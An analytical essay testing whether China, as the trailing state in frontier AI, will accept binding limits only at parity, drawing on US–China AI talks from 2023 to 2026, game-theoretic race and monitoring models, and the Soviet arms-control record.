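# China's engagement with AI governance while behind, as a test of the parity hypothesis

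## The argument and the terms it uses

The parity hypothesis holds that a state that is behind in a race for a strategic technology will refuse any limit that would bind its catch-up until it is roughly level with the leader. The hypothesis is modelled on the Soviet Union, which trailed the United States in long-range nuclear weapons through the 1950s and most of the 1960s. The two governments opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks only in November 1969, by which time the Soviet Union had about as many land-based intercontinental missiles as the United States. The Soviet Union had signed nuclear agreements before then, but under the hypothesis those agreements did not limit its build-up.

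China is the obvious present-day test. Most accounts treat it as the trailing state in artificial intelligence and the United States as the leading state. Yet since 2023 China has issued principles for governing AI, signed an international declaration, held talks with Washington and agreed that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. China may be willing to accept limits, or it may be repeating what Moscow supposedly did. The question is whether it joins only in limits on AI that do not hinder its catch-up, meaning whatever a trailing state does to close the gap, such as building chips, training larger models or copying the leader's methods.

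### The argument in five premises

Anyone who applies the hypothesis to China has to defend five premises:

1. China has been behind the United States in frontier AI.
2. It has nonetheless joined declarations and talks on AI.
3. Nothing that it accepted limits its catch-up.
4. It has declined limits that would.
5. It declined them because it is behind.

The conclusion is that a binding agreement must wait for parity. Here, a limit is "binding" if it stops a state from doing something it would otherwise have done, whether or not the agreement has legal force.

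A list of weak texts that China accepted cannot establish that it has declined anything. A state that has never been offered a burdensome limit will have accepted only easy ones, whether or not it was willing to go further. Showing that China declined a limit requires evidence that it received an offer, or something close to one, and refused.

The claim about China's reasons is harder still to establish, because states refuse limits for many reasons. A government may distrust inspectors, expect the other side to cheat, or dislike arms control on principle. Any of these would lead to the same refusals and would persist after the two sides reached parity. The advice to wait depends on this claim, because parity would make an agreement possible only if the lack of parity had been the obstacle.

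Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* comes close to making the whole argument. McGuire led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he estimated that China was eight months behind and described its interest in AI safety talks as a way to get access to technology it needs to catch up. He thought it extremely unlikely that Beijing would accept meaningful constraints on closing the gap. But he wanted Washington to widen the gap rather than wait for parity.

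### The technical and diplomatic vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. A model at the frontier in 2024 may be ordinary by 2026, so a country can improve quickly and still be behind. Analysts often measure the gap by how many months after an American model a Chinese model of similar ability appears.

In spring 2026 the US company Anthropic gave a limited release to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, credits Mythos with part of the momentum towards AI talks that May. According to Lee, Beijing first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out, but later worried that American firms would keep such systems to themselves while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure stayed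 exposed to them.

Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into training a model. Engineers usually estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and D is the number of word fragments in its training text (tokens). The 6 is there because each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it.

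Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single advanced chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years to do that, while 10,000 such chips would need about 17 days. Training a frontier model therefore depends largely on having enough good chips in one place, and companies need many more to run the model for its users afterwards.

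This is why chips are also subject to export controls, rules that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods abroad. Here the term means the US rules on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, in force since October 2022. Washington has changed them often. In May 2026 Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis who also wrote for DigiChina, described strict control over high-end AI chips and advanced lithography equipment (the machines that print circuits onto silicon), but looser treatment of mid-range chips and some AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200.

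A looser rule did not necessarily mean that chips arrived. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies pointed out in the same forum that the Trump administration had approved H200 sales but Beijing was holding them up. By November the US was tightening its rules again, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs on AI chips among the threats to the détente. The controls slow China's catch-up, but China did not consent to them, so they do not count as a limit it has accepted. They explain much of what Beijing wants from any negotiation. According to McGuire, Chinese companies and government leaders have repeatedly called them the biggest single constraint on the country's AI development.

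Arms control means agreements between rival states to restrict how many weapons they build, what kinds they build, how they test them, or when they may use them. People also use the term for measures that don't restrict weapons. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded one agreement of each kind, the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Hotline Agreement. The difference matters to the parity hypothesis because a hotline doesn't limit what the trailing state can build.

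The nearest AI equivalent is the incident channel, which Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up as a direct line for warnings of serious AI incidents. Some have likened it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Unlike a missile, AI has mostly civilian uses, but McGuire expects Beijing to treat any agreement that limits its AI capabilities as a form of arms control.

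Much of the evidence about these meetings comes from readouts, which are each government's own published summaries and may differ from the other side's. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) listed 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, and the reopening of the Chinese market to American beef and some poultry. It does not mention AI. But on 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*).

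In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two May readouts. Washington advertised deals and Beijing advertised a doctrine, and Liu called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

In September both governments reported the same AI outcomes under different names. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", which the White House called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, regardless of how capable a system is. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the new term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

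An outcome that appears in both governments' readouts is fairly safe to treat as agreed, but one that appears in only one may just be what that government wanted to be known for. Even where the readouts match, they give little detail. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement of September as light on detail.

### Who speaks for each government

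Apart from President Trump, the main voice on the American side since May 2026 has been Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. This slightly odd arrangement came about because the two governments discuss AI alongside trade. On 20 September 2026, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) lists trade, AI and critical minerals as the agenda. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) likewise describes the AI exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

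Bessent also set out the policy publicly in a New York speech on 10 November, saying that the US and China would go on competing in AI but had to work together to reduce its risks (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He leads the AI talks, but the Commerce Department administers the chip export controls that Beijing most wants to discuss.

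Trump's statements do not always match his Treasury Secretary's. At the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while President Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

In China, Xi announces the most important positions himself. He introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative in a speech on 18 October 2023, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) the same day. He Lifeng handles the negotiations with Bessent. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and the ministry's spokespeople explain the results. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that, after the September summit,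 Wang said the two presidents had agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue and to work together to prevent misuse of the technology. The state news agency Xinhua publishes official accounts of Xi's meetings.

Chinese scholars and retired officials discuss AI risk much more freely. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects the views of several of them from around the May summit. It warns that these views do not reflect government policy, though they help shape the domestic debate. The same caution applies to McGuire, who left government and now writes in his own name.

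### The events from 2023 to 2026

- 18 October 2023: Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that China proposes to all countries.
- 1 November 2023: China, the United States and other governments sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain.
- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI, in Geneva.
- 16 November 2024: Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, agree that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
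- 13–15 May 2026: Trump visits Beijing and, by China's account, agrees with Xi to launch a government dialogue on AI.
- 23–25 September 2026: Xi visits Washington, and the two governments agree to establish the AI dialogue and the incident channel.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, where Xi calls for coordination against AI security risks.

According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks for two years between the Geneva talks and the Beijing summit. The nuclear agreement, however, came out of the Geneva round during that time.

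Some of China's language, however, hardly changed. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) uses the same words in its account of what Xi said in Shenzhen three years later. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that still remained at the time of that meeting.

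### What hangs on the answer

If the hypothesis holds, American negotiators who make early offers would spend years, and perhaps make concessions on export controls, to win Chinese signatures on texts that change nothing in China. If it fails, the United States would, by waiting, miss the chance to propose a limit that Beijing would have accepted, and both countries would keep building more capable models without it.

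The harm from the second mistake grows quickly if AI moves as fast as McGuire believes. He says models double in capability every four months, so a two-year wait spans six doublings. He thinks the first mistake also does harm, because Beijing can use a safety dialogue to press for the technology it lacks.

Someone who accepts all five premises still has to decide what to do about the gap. If agreement must wait for parity, the quickest way to get it is to let China catch up by selling it the chips. McGuire rejects this option because Washington would have to hope that a newly powerful China kept its word. He also rejects leaving policy unchanged until an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis frightens Beijing into cooperating.

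His own plan is to tighten export controls until the American lead grows from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He thinks a China that far behind, and afraid of what American models could do to it, would want even modest constraints on the United States badly enough to negotiate a deal and keep it. This plan is nearly the opposite of waiting for parity, though it relies on much the same explanation of why China holds back now.

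## What the parity hypothesis says, and what rival theories predict

### A strong form and a weak form

People who compare China with the Soviet Union can mean either a strong or a weak form of the parity hypothesis. In the strong form, a trailing state will not hold serious talks about limits until it has roughly caught up. In the weak form, it will talk, sign declarations and perhaps set up a hotline, but it will not accept a binding limit on its efforts to catch up.

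If a trailing state negotiates seriously, the strong form of the hypothesis is false, even if the talks fail, but the weak form is false only if the state accepts a limit that requires it to give something up. Talks count as serious here if officials who can commit their governments discuss specific limits, whether or not they agree on any. If talks had to produce a limit to count as serious, the two forms would be the same claim.

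*Before parity*, an April 2026 essay in China Books Review, applies the strong form of the hypothesis to China. It argues that if nuclear history is a guide, with China in the Soviet role, a credible conversation about governing AI will not be possible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. The essay still urges Washington to shape norms before Chinese and open-source developers match Mythos, which Anthropic's founder expected to happen within six to twelve months.

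The essay proposes a pause whenever a new model crosses a defined threshold above the state of the art, so that defenders can prepare. Beijing would promise the same restraint if a Chinese model ever took the lead. In exchange for Chinese restraint, Washington could also let selected Chinese firms test their software with Mythos, with Anthropic's engineers running the tests. The essay states the strong form, but a trailing state could accept these terms under the weak form, because for now the pause would hold back only American companies and the testing would help China.

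### Why a trailing state might refuse

The most familiar reason for a trailing state to refuse a freeze is that holding each side at its present level would make its inferiority permanent. A common ceiling sets one upper limit for both sides, so the leading state has to stop first and the trailing state can rise to the same level. A government that refuses a freeze for this reason need not object to a ceiling.

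It may also refuse because its bargaining power is growing. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that each side weighs the shared benefits of cooperation against its wish for the best possible terms. A state that expects to be stronger in five years can hope for a better deal then. This gives it a reason to put off even a common ceiling, since its height and the rules for checking it are negotiable. But by the same reasoning, a state that expects to fall further behind should settle now.

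The remaining worry is that inspectors may learn more than they were sent to check. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how Britain resisted inspections between the world wars for fear of revealing military weaknesses. China could have a similar worry about AI, because inspectors who counted the chips in a Chinese data centre might also learn how many were smuggled American chips.

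Parity would remove the trailing state's objection to a freeze. The state would still have reason to wait if it still expected to gain, and parity might not reduce its objection to inspection, since a state that is level overall can still have weaknesses to hide.

### A worked example

Suppose that two states between them hold all the world's capability in some technology, and that the trailing state's share is 0.3. If it races on, it reaches 0.5 with probability p and otherwise drops to 0.2. On average, racing gives it

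0.5p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.3p

A freeze gives it 0.3 for certain, so it does better under the freeze only if 0.3 is more than 0.2 + 0.3p, that is, if p is below 1/3.

Racing also costs money and creates dangers, such as accidents. If the freeze spares the trailing state expense and danger worth 0.1, the freeze is worth 0.4 and the threshold for p rises to 2/3. A state that put its chances of catching up at one in two would refuse the freeze without these savings and accept it with them. It is equally far behind in both cases, so its refusal depends on its hope of catching up and how much it minds the expense and danger of trying, not on being behind as such.

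The leading state holds 0.7 and can expect 0.8 − 0.3p from racing. If a freeze saves neither side anything, the leading state prefers it only when p is above 1/3. The trailing state no longer wants a freeze at those values, so no freeze suits both. If the freeze saves each side 0.1, the leading state accepts at any p above zero, and the two can agree whenever p is also below 2/3.

The example assumes that Beijing and Washington agree on p. If Beijing thinks its chances are 0.8 and Washington thinks they are 0.2, Washington will offer a freeze on terms it considers reasonable, and Beijing will reject them. The example also assumes that governments care only about average outcomes. A government that dreaded falling to 0.2 would accept a freeze more readily.

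The example also shows how parity could lead to an agreement. Once the trailing state reaches 0.5, further racing might take it to 0.6 or 0.4. If those are equally likely, racing gains it nothing on average, and even a small saving makes a freeze worthwhile. But a state that expected to overtake its rival would refuse a freeze at 0.5 for the same reason it refused one at 0.3.

### Two rival accounts of what Beijing wants

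McGuire's plan to widen the American lead until Beijing wants a deal is an attempt to lower p in the example. He thinks an effective agreement cannot be reached as long as China believes it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for breaking its word. He estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. It makes up some of the difference by buying American chips, smuggling them or renting them through the cloud, and he thinks tighter export controls could close those routes. He expects Beijing to comply with a deal because the United States, with its better models, could detect cheating and punish it.

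Some of McGuire's evidence points to obstacles that a wider gap would not remove. He cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who believe concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He also thinks Chinese leaders lack the sense of shared danger that the Cuban Missile Crisis gave Washington and Moscow.

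If China had no hope of catching up, it would have options besides racing or signing an agreement. China Books Review warns that the further behind China thinks it is, the greater its incentive for sabotage. McGuire's plan works only if Beijing prefers bargaining to sabotage.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue the opposite of the parity hypothesis, that China strongly prefers AI arms control because it is behind. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank that published the paper in July, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that China trails in foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products) and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down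 while it speeds up.

They also expect China to cheat. American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They cite Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as precedents. A treaty that only the leading state obeyed would raise p instead of freezing it, so a trailing state that planned to cheat would gladly sign.

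McGuire, like Dodge and Hochberg, wants tighter export controls and doubts that China would keep its promises. But McGuire expects Beijing to reject meaningful limits for now, while Dodge and Hochberg expect it to seek them. So if China refused a limit that would slow both countries equally, that would count against Dodge and Hochberg's theory. Signing such a limit would be weaker evidence, because they would see it as the first step in cheating.

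Willingness to accept inspections can be a misleading test of a signatory's sincerity, as Iraq shows. Coe and Vaynman note that Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it meant to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. If China accepted a limit but rejected inspectors, it might be planning to cheat or protecting other secrets.

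### Relative position and arms control

In *Military Technology Races* (1999), the political scientist Vally Koubi starts from the premise that a single innovation can dramatically change the distribution of power. Koubi's example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. If it had succeeded, Soviet nuclear weapons might have lost much of their value.

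Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, examines how a race to develop a new weapon affects the chances of a treaty. Each state decides how much to spend based on its own progress and its rival's. States tend to spend more when they are level. The leader outspends the laggard, and both increase their efforts as the laggard catches up. Treaties that restrict research and development are possible only at the beginning of the race, before any major breakthrough.

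This is close to the reverse of the parity hypothesis. On that view, waiting for the trailing state to catch up means waiting until the race is most intense. But the two views can both be right if they apply to different kinds of limits. The strategic arms talks of 1969 dealt with missiles that both superpowers already knew how to build, whereas Koubi's result concerns limits on inventing something new. A pause on training larger models would be a limit on inventing something new.

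Coe and Vaynman locate the problem in monitoring. In their model, one state may secretly arm and the other may respond with war, an arms race or an offer. The two would both be better off with a deal, since arming is expensive, but the deal has to make cheating unattractive. If the monitoring state relies only on its own spies and satellites, a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, G is what success would gain compared with getting caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what a cheating state could lose. S is the surplus the two states create by having a deal, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. δ discounts future payoffs.

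In an invented example where δ is close to 1, λ is 0.1, S is 5, G is 20 and k is 0.5, the monitoring state needs to catch about 22% of attempts in each period. If G doubles to 40, it needs to catch about 67%. The condition has no term for which state is ahead, so relative position matters only indirectly, for instance if a trailing state has more to gain from cheating successfully.

Inspectors can raise the chance of detecting cheating, but they may also collect information that would help in a war. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors collected no such information, the two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. A deal fails when one side needs more access to trust it than the other can safely give. They test this on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars and the Cold War superpowers, whose arms races together account for almost 40% of the world's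 arming over two centuries.

In their Cold War cases, they compare an early proposal for a nuclear freeze, which failed, with the first strategic arms agreement, which succeeded. They attribute the later success to better monitoring from outside, without inspectors. The Soviet Union was also catching up in missiles over the same period, so the agreement fits the parity hypothesis, but better monitoring is another plausible cause.

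The theory gives no simple forecast for AI. Coe and Vaynman expect limits to be harder to monitor when a capability closely resembles its civilian versions, with warships as an easy case and cyber weapons as a hard one. But they think inspections reveal fewer military secrets when civilian firms own the sites and keep few such secrets there, as is true of many data centres. A closed state would still risk more than an open one by letting inspectors in.

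Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add an obstacle unrelated to inspection. Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and governments do not want to give up the valuable civilian ones. China might refuse a limit on AI to protect the use of AI in its factories and hospitals, and would still have that reason at parity.

### Models of AI races with a laggard

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. The prize is artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Racing is faster, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which harms both countries. If both pause, the leading state keeps its better odds of building superintelligence first, so a mutual pause works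 much like a freeze.

Suppose that the leading state is already pausing. The trailing state prefers to pause as well only if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

C is how bad losing control would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and s is the chance that a winner who raced keeps control, which is 85%. B is how much speed a state gains by racing, and P is the leading state's chance of winning if both behave alike. A wider gap raises P, so the further behind a state is, the more it must fear losing control before it will join a pause.

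When the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable (W = 1 and B = 1.5), the model's formulas give the following results, with the gap measured on its own scale.

| Gap | Leading state's chance of winning | Cost at which the trailing state joins a pause | Outcome if the cost is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | A mutual pause can hold if each trusts the other |
| 0.1 | 73% | 2.8 | Both race |
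| 0.2 | 88% | 3.6 | The leading state pauses and the trailing state races |

This supports part of the parity hypothesis, because a trailing state that rejects a pause at a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 could accept one when level. But approaching parity is dangerous, because as the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, the leading state stops pausing and both states race. Parity also doesn't guarantee a pause. If the two states rate the harm from losing control below 1.6, they race even when level. Nor is parity always necessary, since in this case a trailing state that rated the harm above about 4.2 would join a pause however far behind it was.

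*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that near-equals have more trouble keeping an agreement. In its model, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs twelve months to catch up. During a mutual pause, the leader therefore has up to a year to notice that the follower is secretly advancing and to restart its programme.

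That time shrinks as computing power grows, even while both sides keep the agreement, because a programme that starts later has more chips. In Gan's main example, the two countries can sustain a pause for 18.9 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either gains from the deal. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Those two countries could not start an agreement unless monitoring became cheaper, and halving its cost would be enough.

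One of Gan's variations favours the parity hypothesis. In the main example, the two countries would get equal shares of control if they raced. If the leader would get 55% instead, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last month at which the pause is sustainable falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60%, it falls to 2.9. So a follower that expects to lose has less reason to cooperate, even if having less computing power makes it easier to monitor.

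Gan's payoffs are illustrative. The model assumes that each country expects the same share of control from cooperating as from an open race, which makes agreement easier than it might be for China. In the worked example above, this is the case where p is exactly 1/3 and the trailing state loses nothing by accepting a freeze. The model therefore leaves out the main reason for refusal under the parity hypothesis, the hope of doing better by racing. It is more useful for judging whether an agreement would last than whether a trailing state with that hope would want one.

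The leading state could also offer the laggard something in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, studies a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The bargain can be self-enforcing, but when technological supremacy is very valuable, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is within a middle range. Such a bargain would bind a state that was still behind, so the weak form of the hypothesis rules it out unless what the leader shares lets the laggard catch up by another route. One objection to this kind of sharing, found in Dodge and Hochberg's paper, is that some of the technology and trained staff that spread under the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s ended up in nuclear weapons programmes.

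A trailing state may also hold back without any agreement. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models states that decide whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Chinese caution could therefore look like acceptance of a limit but disappear as the gap closed, which is the opposite of what someone waiting for parity would hope to see.

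### What each theory predicts

The table lists each theory's predictions about how a trailing state will behave. Some entries extend a theory to a case its proponents do not discuss. A dash means the theory makes no clear prediction.

| Theory | Declarations and talks | Freeze | Common ceiling | As the gap narrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity hypothesis, strong form | May sign declarations, but holds no serious talks | Refuses | Refuses to negotiate one | Serious talks begin near parity |
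| Parity hypothesis, weak form | Joins both | Refuses | May accept one high enough to leave its catch-up alone | Becomes willing to accept a freeze |
| McGuire | Joins talks to gain technology | Refuses while it hopes to catch up | Wants one if it is far behind and afraid | Becomes less willing to accept limits |
| Dodge and Hochberg | Promotes both | Signs and cheats | Signs and cheats | Has less to gain from slowing the leader |
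| Koubi | — | Possible only before a major breakthrough | Possible only before a major breakthrough | Both sides spend more and a treaty is harder to reach |
| Coe and Vaynman | Joins where no one needs to inspect anything | Accepts if monitoring is good enough and safe enough | Accepts on the same condition | No change unless monitoring or the temptation to cheat changes |
| Roussel and colleagues | — | Accepts if it fears losing control enough | — | Needs less fear to accept, but both sides may race near parity |
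| Gan | — | Accepts if monitoring costs less than it gains | — | Agreements need more monitoring and end sooner |

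## What Moscow accepted and refused before it reached parity

The parity hypothesis generalises from one country, the Soviet Union, so it should describe Soviet behaviour correctly. *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article from the week after the Geneva AI talks of May 2024, gives the usual version, in which real negotiation began only once the Soviet Union was close to parity. The record supports this fairly well for missiles, but not for nuclear tests or missile defence.

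### How far behind Moscow was

Analysts usually count strategic forces in launchers, meaning missile silos, submarine missile tubes and long-range bombers. ICBMs are land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles. The figures below come from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The printed Soviet totals for these years don't match the sum of the separate columns, so the table uses the sum.

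| End of year | US launchers | Soviet launchers | US ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 1,812 | 302 | 597 | 80 | 4,050 | 589 |
| 1967 | 2,268 | 947 | 1,054 | 701 | 5,330 | 1,349 |
| 1969 | 2,109 | 1,431 | 1,054 | 1,053 | 4,986 | 1,815 |
| 1972 | 2,167 | 2,207 | 1,054 | 1,547 | 7,873 | 2,573 |

American intelligence estimates from the time were similar. One in the State Department's archives gives Moscow 105 to 120 working ICBM launchers in October 1963, somewhat more than the FAS figure. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* lists 1,527 in October 1972.

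The Soviet Union matched the United States in ICBMs, to within one missile, in 1969 and in launchers of all kinds by 1972. It had fewer warheads in every year through 1989, when the FAS figures end. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) adds that American forces were more likely to survive an attack. Claims that Moscow negotiated at parity therefore refer to parity in missiles.

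### Agreements that cost Moscow little

In 1962 Washington proposed several measures to prevent accidental war. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's once-classified history of its work under President Johnson, ACDA (2025), records that Moscow accepted only the hotline of June 1963, which did not limit any weapons. Moscow refused to give notice of major military movements, host observation posts or exchange military missions except as part of a plan for general disarmament.

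The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon. Moscow had already endorsed the idea in 1963. The treaty did not stop the one Soviet weapon that came close to breaking it, a missile designed to send its warhead into orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth once. Washington held that a partial orbit did not violate the treaty. It also played down the danger in an official statement (LBJ Library, 2025), on the grounds that the United States could absorb a surprise attack with no warning and still destroy the attacker.

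The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Moscow signed in July 1968, mainly limited other countries. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to admit international inspectors, but the Soviet Union refused inspections on its own territory. The nuclear powers promised only to negotiate in good faith about their own arsenals, and ACDA notes that neither superpower would let Burma, India or Romania write concrete disarmament measures into the text. Moscow also badly wanted to block a proposed NATO nuclear fleet that would have given West Germany a share in nuclear weapons, and the treaty ruled it out.

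Moscow made one promise in this period that would have required it to give up more. In April 1964, by arrangement with Johnson, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said he would stop building two large plutonium reactors. Nobody could inspect the sites, and ACDA doubts that the Soviet Union kept its word.

### Whether the test bans cost Moscow anything

Nuclear testing is the hardest part of the record to reconcile with the parity hypothesis. From late 1958 until September 1961, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain suspended all testing without a treaty. At the end of 1958, the Soviet Union had 56 launchers and the United States had 1,620. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, classes the moratorium as a partial success that later failed.

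Moscow ended the moratorium with a long series of tests, including the largest explosion ever set off. It may have spent part of the pause preparing them. But for nearly three years, while very far behind, it had held back from testing weapons it wanted.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. The Soviet Union had done nearly all its testing in the atmosphere and had carried out only two underground tests. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that underground testing was harder and more expensive, and that Americans had more experience of it. He expected the treaty to slow Soviet progress and prolong the American lead. The treaty was a binding limit in the sense used here, because it stopped tests that Moscow would otherwise have held.

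Some of those tests would have extended a Soviet lead. In 1965 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought the Soviet Union was ahead in large nuclear weapons, which are the hardest to test underground. It could keep testing smaller weapons, in which it was behind. The treaty also did not slow missile production, and the number of Soviet launchers rose sevenfold over the next nine years. Catching up in warhead design became more expensive under the treaty but remained possible. The weak form of the hypothesis survives only if the counterexamples are restricted to limits that prevent a state from catching up, and exclude those that only make it slower or more expensive.

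Moscow came close to accepting more. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Khrushchev offered to allow two or three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all tests, including underground ones. Washington and London asked for seven, and Moscow would not go above three. Khrushchev withdrew the offer when negotiations on the limited treaty began.

A total ban would have severely restricted Soviet warhead development when the Americans had about seven times as many warheads. Khrushchev may have expected a refusal. But officials on both sides bargained over specific numbers, so the talks were serious, and that counts against the strong form of the hypothesis.

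### What Moscow refused

Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic work and inspected every country for violations. No state could have used its UN veto to escape punishment. The United States, the only country with the bomb, would have given up its weapons once the system was running. The plan formally set the same limit of zero weapons for every country, but until the last stage it would have preserved the American monopoly and stopped a Soviet programme that produced a bomb in 1949. Moscow's refusal fits the hypothesis, but it also fits a dislike of foreign inspectors or of losing the veto.

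In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, which would have let the United States and the Soviet Union fly over each other's territory to check for preparations for war. Moscow refused, but the proposal would not have limited weapons. Overflights would have revealed how weak the Soviet Union was. According to FAS, it had only 22 long-range bombers at the end of 1956, while the United States had 1,470. The refusal is better evidence for Coe and Vaynman's theory about inspection than for the parity hypothesis.

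Johnson's proposal of January 1964 is the clearest case in the hypothesis's favour. He suggested that the two countries explore a verified freeze on the numbers and characteristics of their strategic missiles and bombers. At December 1963 force levels, the freeze would have fixed the American advantage in launchers at six to one. The Soviet Union added about 1,900 launchers by 1972, so the freeze would have prevented most of its catch-up.

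Soviet diplomats complained that the freeze would still allow the NATO fleet, left out shorter-range missiles, and required too much inspection. They did not say that they needed time to catch up. Ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin hinted in private that some agreement might be possible without the inspections, but made no counterproposal. ACDA concluded that Moscow would not accept measures that preserved American nuclear superiority.

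That was an adversary's inference, but American officials knew their proposals favored the United States. ACDA's staff noted in 1965 that cutting both arsenals by the same percentage would work to the American advantage. Moscow had also refused to stop producing material for bombs, saying that inspection might reveal the size of its stockpile. The Joint Chiefs warned that a halt might no longer benefit the United States once Soviet stocks had grown.

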